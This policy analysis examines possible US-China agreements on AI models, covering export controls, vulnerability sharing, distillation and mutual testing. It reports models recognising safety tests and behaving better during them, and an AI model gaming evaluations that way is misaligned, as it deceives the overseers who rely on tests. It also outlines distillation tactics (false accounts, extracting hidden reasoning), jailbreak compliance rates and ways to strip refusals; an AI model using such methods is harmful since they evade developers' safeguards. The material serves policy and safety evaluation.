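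The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The reasons for it appear in a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters obtained. Lutnick's main concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*).

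The order took more away from Americans and allies than from customers in China, whom Anthropic did not serve anyway. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given key institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, access to Mythos so that they could search for security flaws. The order made no exception for allies. Chinese developers used the opportunity. Gordon reports that Z.ai, a Beijing company, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the following Monday, and that its shares rose by more than 30% that day. The company said that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

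Washington lifted its order in two stages. On 26 June, a Commerce Department letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The department then withdrew the order altogether. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin of 6 July lists the withdrawal among the week's American measures. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the return of both models to 1 July.

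### DeepSeek in federal offices

Washington has so far mainly restricted its own use of Chinese models. On 24 July, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had, but the government published the order only on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies had 60 days to request an exception from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with a "compelling justification". Counted from 24 July, that period ended four weeks before publication. The order does not cover national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek's use in some of them.

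Most of the order's reasons concern DeepSeek's own online service. Its servers are in China, where the state has broad powers to obtain company data, and an official's questions could reveal government business. These reasons apply much less to a copy of DeepSeek's weights running on a computer in Virginia, which doesn't have to send anything to China. The order still covers such copies, along with third-party products built on them. It also cites the risk that the models themselves may contain malware.

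Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). American cloud companies also sell Chinese models. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 and that Amazon's cloud service added Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October.

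This openness is not guaranteed. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks. US officials then suggested wider restrictions, including a national emergency declaration that would limit commercial dealings in Chinese models. Just Security reports that 179 AI companies signed a letter against restricting Chinese open-weight models, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined them later, though Anthropic did not sign.

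### China's draft export controls

Beijing has been considering limits of its own. In early July, Reuters reported that MOFCOM had spent the past month discussing foreign access to China's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released. According to a Financial Times report two weeks later, summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), officials were considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models while still letting them use the models online. Companies warned that tighter controls would make it harder for them to compete abroad.

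Reports of the talks also mention a three-tier scheme, which The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* attributes to a panel of Chinese legal scholars rather than to MOFCOM. Basic tools would need a light filing, stronger ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* records that leaders of Chinese laboratories said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month that they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

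The proposals MOFCOM published on 16 October are milder than the summer reports suggested. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology. The controls would exempt access through APIs, websites and apps, and anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

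The list of outright bans retains something like the scholars' top tier, but in a narrow form. It includes the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). These bans depend on a model's training data or an agent's use, not on capability. A very capable model trained on ordinary data could therefore avoid a ban, though it might still need a licence.

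One part has applied since 16 October and requires exporters to register certain technology transfers. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account said companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Public comments closed on 15 November, and MOFCOM does not appear to have issued final rules since.

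Under the Chinese draft, Beijing would supervise the transfer of technology but not online use, whereas the American order of June cut off online use of two models whose weights Anthropic had never offered to anyone. A clause that promised "access" without specifying whether it meant online use or technology transfer would let each government keep the control it cares about most and still claim to comply.

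### Notice before access is cut

Under the mildest term, each government would promise to warn the other government and affected users perhaps 30 days before restricting a model already on sale. Anthropic's customers got no warning in June and lost access to both models the day the order arrived.

A promise that covered only American models would give China almost nothing, because the leading ones are not sold there. China would gain much more from advance notice of American restrictions on Chinese models. That notice would protect DeepSeek's sales and help American companies that have built products on Chinese models. In return, MOFCOM could promise notice of new export limits. Its October draft gave partial notice, allowing a month for comments on the main rules but imposing a registration duty from the day of publication.

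The law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies to prepare for losing access to a model after a sudden policy change. Its suggestions include using several models, separating systems in China from those in the United States, and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. A notice clause would make some of this preparation less urgent, though a careful company would still want a reserve model.

A 30-day warning would also give a hostile intelligence service 30 days to use the model as heavily as it can, so any notice clause would need an exception for emergencies. Washington would surely have invoked that exception in June. Even in an emergency, the clause could require the restricting government to give its reasons within a week and review the measure within a month, which would have been an improvement on an unpublished order.

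Neither country would need a new statute to require notice. The Commerce Department can impose a control on one company by letter, and American export law exempts such decisions from the usual period of public comment. The president could direct the department to give notice, and MOFCOM could write a notice period into its final rules. A later president could drop the practice just as easily. Congress would have to act to create the firmer arrangement Anthropic wants, a statutory process for blocking unsafe models that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

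### A list of ordinary models

The two governments could also agree not to restrict ordinary commercial models. A rule would work better than a list of named models, which would be out of date within months. For example, the rule could exempt any model that is no more capable than the best one already available for download. In June, Gordon put DeepSeek's V4 at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models released in February and March. Under such a rule, Washington would have had little reason to stop a Chinese company from using either American model, because V4 already gave it similar abilities. One weakness of the rule is that a customer could still train a model on a closed model's answers.

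Beijing would gain a guarantee against the kind of emergency ban that American officials floated in July, and American businesses would gain secure access to cheap models. In June, a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. Fable 5 was the stronger model, but many customers don't need the strongest model for routine work.

The benefit to American developers is less clear. A government's promise not to forbid sales would not oblige companies to sell, and Anthropic's ownership rule would remain. A company that did want Chinese customers would have to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration's content controls, and a chatbot that followed Chinese censorship rules would bring the company trouble at home. The list would therefore mostly protect trade in one direction, and American negotiators would want something else in return.

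Both governments would want exceptions, since both will keep foreign models out of their own offices. The exceptions could distinguish Chinese weights running on American computers from services that send American data to China, which the DeepSeek order does not do. Just Security also proposes that every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, should pass safety tests before it goes on the US market. It argues that China could hardly object, since it already screens foreign models. That is a fair argument for the right to set conditions, but the Chinese screening it describes covers content, so an American regulator would learn little from Chinese approval about the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

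In the United States, the list could begin as a presidential commitment not to use emergency trade powers against listed models, though Congress or a later president could undo it. Mandatory safety tests would need legislation. Chinese law already allows foreign developers to apply, so any change would have to be in how the regulator applies its content rules.

### Access for hospitals and banks

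Glasswing and the Commerce Department's letter of 26 June are both based on the idea that a model too dangerous for the public may still go to selected users. In principle, these could include a Chinese hospital or bank. The two governments would agree on a list of institutions. Each institution would submit its own software, prove ownership, and receive a report of the flaws and their fixes. Anthropic would run the model and keep the weights.

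China would gain because its hospitals, for example, would be harder to attack. The United States would gain less, and less directly, because banks in the two countries deal with each other and criminals use badly defended computers in one country to attack others. Washington would also have some leverage, since it could end the access at any time.

But a model that can find a flaw in a Chinese hospital's database can also find it in an American hospital's if both use the same product. Anthropic's 2025 argument about legal pressure applies especially to China's largest banks, because the state owns them. The Chinese side would also have doubts about sending a bank's source code to an American company that must obey American courts and security agencies. It could make much the same case against American servers that the Department of Homeland Security made against DeepSeek's.

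When Hugging Face was broken into in July, it first tried to use an American closed model to help analyse the intrusion, according to Just Security. The model's safeguards misclassified the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and that worked. So defenders may need a version with fewer safeguards, which is the version Washington would be most reluctant to share. Chinese defenders also already have GLM-5.2 without an agreement. Mythos 5 might find much more than GLM-5.2, but its advantage will shrink as Chinese companies build their own versions, which AsiaOne reports they are trying to do.

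Anthropic would have to change its terms, and the Commerce Department would have to promise not to treat the access as a forbidden export. Beijing would have to let sensitive code leave the country, which its data-security rules make difficult. Just a request for Mythos alarmed the National Security Council, so this term has little chance while the model is still ahead.

### Sharing the flaws instead of the model

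Both countries could get much of the same protection without giving anyone the model. Suppose an American model finds a flaw in a free software library that hospitals in both countries use to store scans. The model's developer confirms the flaw and privately tells the library's maintainers, who write a fix. On the day they publish it, CISA and its Chinese counterpart receive the same notice, which lists the affected versions, the danger and how to update. A Chinese developer whose model found a flaw would do the same.

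Timing matters because releasing a repair also helps attackers. They can compare the old code with the new, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who has not updated. A hospital that hears about the repair a week late is exposed for that week. A first notice could give only the coming repair's date and urgency, so that hospitals can have staff ready without anyone learning where the flaw is.

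China's rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, make earlier sharing difficult. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. An American developer that warned a Chinese manufacturer would have to assume that the Chinese government would know about the flaw before it was fixed. The rules also forbid anyone from sharing information about undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory could therefore warn Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but not CISA.

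China has enforced these duties. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used around the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too.

Notices sent on the day of the repair would avoid the problem, since the flaw would no longer be secret. They also would not require the US to change its law. The clause could exclude flaws that US agencies find themselves, because the government has an internal process for deciding whether to disclose those flaws or keep them for intelligence work.

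This makes flaw sharing the easiest of these terms to accept, but its benefits would be modest. Software makers already publish notices of their repairs, and Chinese officials can read them. The clause would speed up warnings, name who receives them, and include a promise not to delay them because of where the users live. It would not protect a bank's private software, which no American model would ever have access to. Chinese officials who fear Mythos as a weapon would still have to trust its owner to report every flaw it found.

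### Limits on future open-weight models

The terms so far mostly cover models that someone can switch off. Open-weight models need a different clause because published weights cannot be recalled. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and deleting them from its own page would not affect the copies that users already have. Users can also alter the weights and share the result under another name, so a search for the original file would miss many modified versions.

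K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running the model takes far more expensive equipment, so governments could still reduce its use. Washington could forbid American cloud companies to host it, for example. But neither Washington nor Beijing could find every copy, and a criminal group with rented or stolen computing power would ignore the ban.

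A limit can therefore cover only models that developers have not yet published. MOFCOM's draft exempts technology that is already public, and the summer consultations also raised the possibility of applying any curbs only to future models. If the new registration duty requires developers to register before they release the weights, Beijing could intervene at that stage. An agreement might set a start date and a level of dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws as well as Mythos does. A developer whose model reached that level would tell its government, say, 60 days before release, and the government could block the release of the weights while still allowing online use.

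Both countries would gain some protection against criminals getting a downloadable model like Mythos. American companies would lose access to future free models, as the signatories of the July letter feared. China has more to lose commercially, because free weights have helped its developers win users abroad. In one week of June, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform offering many models, were all Chinese. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept a limit that did not also bind American developers of open-weight models, such as Nvidia and Google.

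This would be legally harder for the United States than for China. MOFCOM can add a technology to its export control catalogue after a month of consultation. American export rules generally do not apply to published material, and requiring people to ask before publishing would invite a First Amendment challenge. The US government would probably need a new law to make the promise binding, and might still have to defend that law in court.

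## Terms on copying a model through its answers

Even if a company keeps its model's weights private, customers can use the model's answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. The US government accuses Chinese developers of using it to copy American models on an industrial scale, and the Chinese government rejects the accusation. A clause on distillation would have to distinguish the copying that both governments could forbid from the ordinary uses that developers in both countries make of the technique every day.

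### How distillation works

Developers choose prompts that exercise the skill they want, such as repairing faulty code. They send the prompts to a stronger model, the "teacher", and save its answers. They discard bad answers, such as code that fails when run, and train their own model, the "student", on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the student gives a higher probability to each successive word of the teacher's answer. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new prompts of the same kind much as the teacher would.

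AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They could keep reusing the examples without paying OpenAI again.

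Some methods go beyond collecting ordinary answers. The reasoning that leading models produce before answering is valuable training material, but developers often hide much of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek prompting Claude, Anthropic's model, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A student model can learn from grades like these on its own answers.

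The student picks up selected skills, and only as far as the prompts cover them. It does not get the teacher's weights or full abilities, and its developer still needs advanced chips to train it. A US State Department cable quoted by Shepparton News says that distilled models may match the original only "on select benchmarks". The cable also alleges that the distillers deliberately strip out security measures. Distillation does not require this, since a developer could also train the student on the teacher's refusals. But a developer who wants coding skill has little reason to keep the refusals, and would have to build safeguards separately.

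### Permitted use, broken terms and false accounts

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the licences of many open-weight models allow anyone to train on their outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. A customer who signs up under its real name and breaks this restriction has broken a contract, and the company can close the account or sue. A developer that sets up accounts for fake customers, or uses a reseller to get around a ban, has also deceived the company about whom it is serving.

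Copying a model this way is not clearly theft under the law, though Americans usually call it that. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune that US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a company has a weak claim to own what its model writes. Fraud and breach of contract are better grounds for a case, though an American court would struggle to enforce a judgment against a company in Hangzhou.

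### The 2026 accusations

According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. Anthropic published its first counts of suspected copying in February 2026. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the accusation in a June letter to two senators.

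| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | (as above) | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | (as above) | Coding and use of software tools |
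| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Almost 25,000 | Not itemised, but Anthropic feared help in catching up with its Mythos model |

The Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so anyone looking at a single account might have noticed nothing. The totals also don't reliably show how much a company gained. DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, but its 150,000 exchanges are still thirty times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers selected.

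On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and they call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy. They also say DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

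The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and used a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". Their software automatically switched to another route if an American company blocked one. The agencies believe the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but do not accuse it of directing them, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out.

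A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning attributed that development to self-reliance and told Washington to stop its smears. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry did not answer the specific charges, and the six companies are not known to have done so.

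### The Chinese objection and the American reply

Beijing had made a fuller case in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no evidence or legal backing and amounted to a double standard. It said large multinationals consider distillation a common industry technique, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models themselves.

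The ministry also argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the American ones to be copies. The dates support this in part. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5, the model it allegedly copied, had been on sale for only about 18 days because of the June export order. That seems far too short to build a model of K3's size from Fable's answers, but it could be enough to improve one that was nearly finished. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

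Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology is unacceptable. This is a good answer to the argument that distillation is standard practice, because opening 25,000 fraudulent accounts is not standard even if training on another model's answers is. The fact that American companies also borrow from Chinese ones does not help Beijing's case much. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models, but they can download those models without deceiving anyone.

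The charge of a double standard is stronger on training data. Johnson (2026) notes in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over the use of their work. An American company can reply that it read the open web, while the Chinese companies got around access controls. That distinction is real, but it narrows the complaint from "theft of intellectual property" to one about access.

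### How much of China's progress it explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The quantities support the second view, though not decisively. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion tokens of answers from American models would have been less than 1% of the total. But a small number of well-chosen examples late in training can have a large effect.

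American companies' countermeasures offer a rough test. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99 percent the reasoning text that outsiders could extract. The following month, Z.AI missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on such safeguards.

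This is the best evidence so far that distillation saves Chinese developers time, but it comes from one anonymous source. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. Distillation clearly helps, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it is "the main reason."

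### How investigators name a company, and how they can err

Investigators first look for unusual patterns, such as thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill. They link the accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. To identify the company behind the accounts, Anthropic used internet addresses, technical details of the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans.

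Each step can go wrong. Resellers deliberately mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so a count may include people who were not distilling the model. A data contractor could collect answers and sell them to several developers. Proof that a company's employees collected answers does not show that the company trained a particular model on them. Anthropic's post gives totals and describes its methods but includes no logs that an outsider could check.

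The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI contains at least one plain error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but the dates would still be wrong. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's alleged sources, though OpenAI published that model for anyone to download under a permissive licence. These mistakes do not refute the rest of the advisory, but a Chinese lawyer would start with details like these when challenging it.

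Automatic detection can mistake honest customers for copiers. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, according to Zhou. If that rate applies to accounts, a company with ten million honest customers could still wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them. The three agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so a wrongly flagged customer might get worse answers and never find out.

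### Clauses that negotiators could write

**A shared definition.** Kratsios's phrase is a reasonable start, but "large-scale", "covert" and "industrial" need definitions. The clause could prohibit developers from systematically collecting a closed model's answers to train a competing model while hiding their identity, location or purpose. It would expressly permit developers to distil their own models, open-weight models within their licences, and any model whose owner consents. Beijing would agree that using false accounts is wrong. In return, it would get a written statement that ordinary distillation is legitimate, which would make sanctions against a model like K3 harder to justify.

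China's main difficulty would be that Beijing would have to police the terms of a service that American companies refuse to sell to Chinese developers. It would probably ask for a lawful way to buy access in return. A volume threshold would also miss small military projects. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* describes researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army using distillation to train small, specialised models. A few thousand answers may be enough for that, and neither government would let the other inspect its military laboratories.

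**Customer identity checks.** American companies, cloud platforms and resellers could verify who owns a business customer, record who the final user is, and share information about suspicious accounts. They can do this without an agreement with China, and Anthropic has already tightened verification for the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters used most. Under an agreement, Beijing would close transfer stations. It may already have the legal grounds, because a reseller that offers Claude to the Chinese public is offering a model that the country's internet regulator has not approved. Closing them would deprive Chinese developers and many ordinary users of a convenient route to American models.

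An agreement could set a procedure for handling evidence. An American company would give its case to the US government, which would check it and pass it to Beijing within, say, 30 days. The case would include dates, sample prompts, network addresses and the reasons for suspecting a particular company. The accused company would have 45 days to respond. Engineers named by both governments would then judge separately whether someone extracted the answers, whether the accused company was responsible, and whether it trained a model on them. Chinese companies could bring cases too, which would oblige China's Commerce Ministry to support its claim about American distillation with evidence.

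The accuser would worry about revealing how it detects distillation, so the engineers might inspect its logs on its premises without taking copies. The accused would be even less willing to show its training data. The accuser could do without that data by giving suspected accounts harmless but unusual answers, such as working code with odd variable names. If a Chinese model later reproduced the oddities, that would be evidence that it had been trained on those answers. China might be slightly receptive to such a procedure. AsiaOne reported that when US Commerce Department officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, though they promised nothing concrete.

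**Consequences for firms.** After a first finding against it, a company could pay for the access it took and give up the accounts. After a second, its own government could fine it, and the other government could restrict its trade. Washington would hold off on sanctions while a case was under way. This would be a small concession. Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department has already refrained from blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, and by mid-October the US government had blacklisted no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Penalties should also fall on companies rather than models. According to Zhou's summary, a Senate defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models "substantially derived" from those of listed Chinese companies, including through distillation. The ban could cover models from an American developer who had lawfully trained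 on a Chinese model's answers.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The closest precedent is the agreement Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached in Washington in September 2015, after months of American threats to impose sanctions over hacking. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also promised to answer requests for information about malicious cyber activity promptly, and set up a regular dialogue between ministers to review the answers.

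This wording would not cover most of the distillation that Washington alleges. It binds governments, but the accused are companies, and the agencies claim only that Beijing probably knew, which falls short of knowing support. Also, a company that pays for an account under a false name is not breaking into a computer in the sense the drafters had in mind. A distillation clause would have to oblige each government to stop its private companies, which is a heavier duty than restraining its own hackers.

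The promise did coincide with a fall in hacking. *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye, studied 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. FireEye saw them compromise about 60 networks in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met, so their agreement cannot fully explain it. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese operations, and American pressure, including the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and the hackers may have become harder to detect. Many analysts believe that the work passed from the army to more skilful teams under China's Ministry of State Security.

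By 2018 American officials had concluded that China was no longer keeping its promise. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. In December the Justice Department charged two men with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and alleged that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said the campaign began in 2014, so at least some of the theft had apparently continued while FireEye's count was falling. China denied the charges.

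Groups linked to the Chinese government are still hacking organisations worldwide and stealing sensitive data, according to *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an October advisory from agencies in several countries, including the FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK. These thefts break the 2015 promise only if their purpose was to help Chinese companies compete.

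The record suggests that a promise backed by a credible threat can reduce the activity for a year or two, or at least make it less visible. A promise on distillation would be somewhat easier to monitor, because American companies can count the requests that reach their own servers. But if the count fell, they would have trouble telling whether Chinese developers had stopped, been blocked by the new safeguards, or found better resellers. Washington would learn more by asking Beijing for something observable, such as the closure of specific transfer stations that Washington had named.

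## Terms for testing each other's models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has been testing Chinese models since 2025. It can download published weights without permission, but Chinese testers cannot download the weights of closed American models. A testing agreement would start from this unequal position, and its value to each side would depend on the kind of access it gave.

### What a tester can learn

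*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the main kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. With white-box access, the tester can examine the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access, the paper's own term, covers the training data, the documentation and the results of the developer's internal tests. The paper argues that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and so could easily miss a fault that appears only after an unusual phrase.

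Two governments bargaining over access would need somewhat finer steps.

| Access | What a tester can learn | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Which dangers the developer tested for, and what it reports finding | Only what it chose to publish |
| Ordinary queries | How the public version behaves and how easily users can trick it | Answers that a rival could use for distillation |
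| Queries with safeguards removed | The most dangerous help the model can give | The dangerous answers as well as the harmless ones |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Abilities that the model's refusals normally hide | A version of the model without those refusals |
| Inspection of weights | How the model arrives at an answer, and which prompts defeat its defences | The whole model, if the tester can copy the weights |

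Removing safeguards can mean undoing the training that makes a model refuse some requests, or turning off the separate filters that developers run to block dangerous prompts and answers. When CAISI measures what an American model can do, it uses a version with the filters off but the trained refusals in place. With the filters on, a low score could mean either that the model lacks an ability or that a filter stopped it.

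Fine-tuning goes further, because a few examples may be enough to make a model discuss a pathogen it had refused to discuss. With the weights, a tester can also calculate how each small change to a prompt alters the chance of a forbidden answer, and so find a successful attack much faster than by guessing. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which testers could do all this on the developer's system without being able to take the weights away.

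*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that black-box access produces results that reflect how a system behaves in use and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Rivals may be unwilling to allow each other much more than that.

Testers have since found that some models recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem that deeper access only partly solves. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a research lab, found this ability in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. A model that behaves better whenever it suspects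 it is being tested could pass a test in either country and still misbehave in ordinary use.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI downloads the weights of Chinese models from Hugging Face and runs them on cloud servers it controls, so the developer never sees the test questions. It accesses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through APIs.

| Chinese model and date of results | CAISI's overall finding | A telling score |
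|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Behind American models in performance and security | R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests after a common trick, against 8% for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% on a set of hacking tasks, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | 44% on a private software test, against 78% for GPT-5.5 |
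| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | 21% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, against 57% for Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (cyber only, with the UK) | Well below the best American models | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models |

CAISI turns scores into months using a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two. CAISI (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

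DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek's account differs from CAISI's mainly in the choice of tests. V4 roughly matched the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek reported, but it fell behind on others, including some that CAISI or outside organisations keep private. Developers can choose tests that favour their models, and the training data may include questions from public tests. CAISI says it settled its list of tests before it saw the results. The choice of tests matters for any clause that exempts models no stronger than the best one already available for download, because the two sides could disagree by half a year about how strong that model is.

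Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offer some support for CAISI's figures. Like CAISI, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. It also found the model four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities overall. Because the two institutes work closely together, UK AISI's agreement is weaker confirmation than a Chinese laboratory's would be.

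CAISI's presentation gives Chinese readers reasons for suspicion. In NIST's announcement of the 2025 results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited them as proof that "American AI dominates". The evaluation also counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. However, some of CAISI's findings have been favorable to Chinese models. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in May it found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), no publicly known attack hijacked an agent built on the Chinese model.

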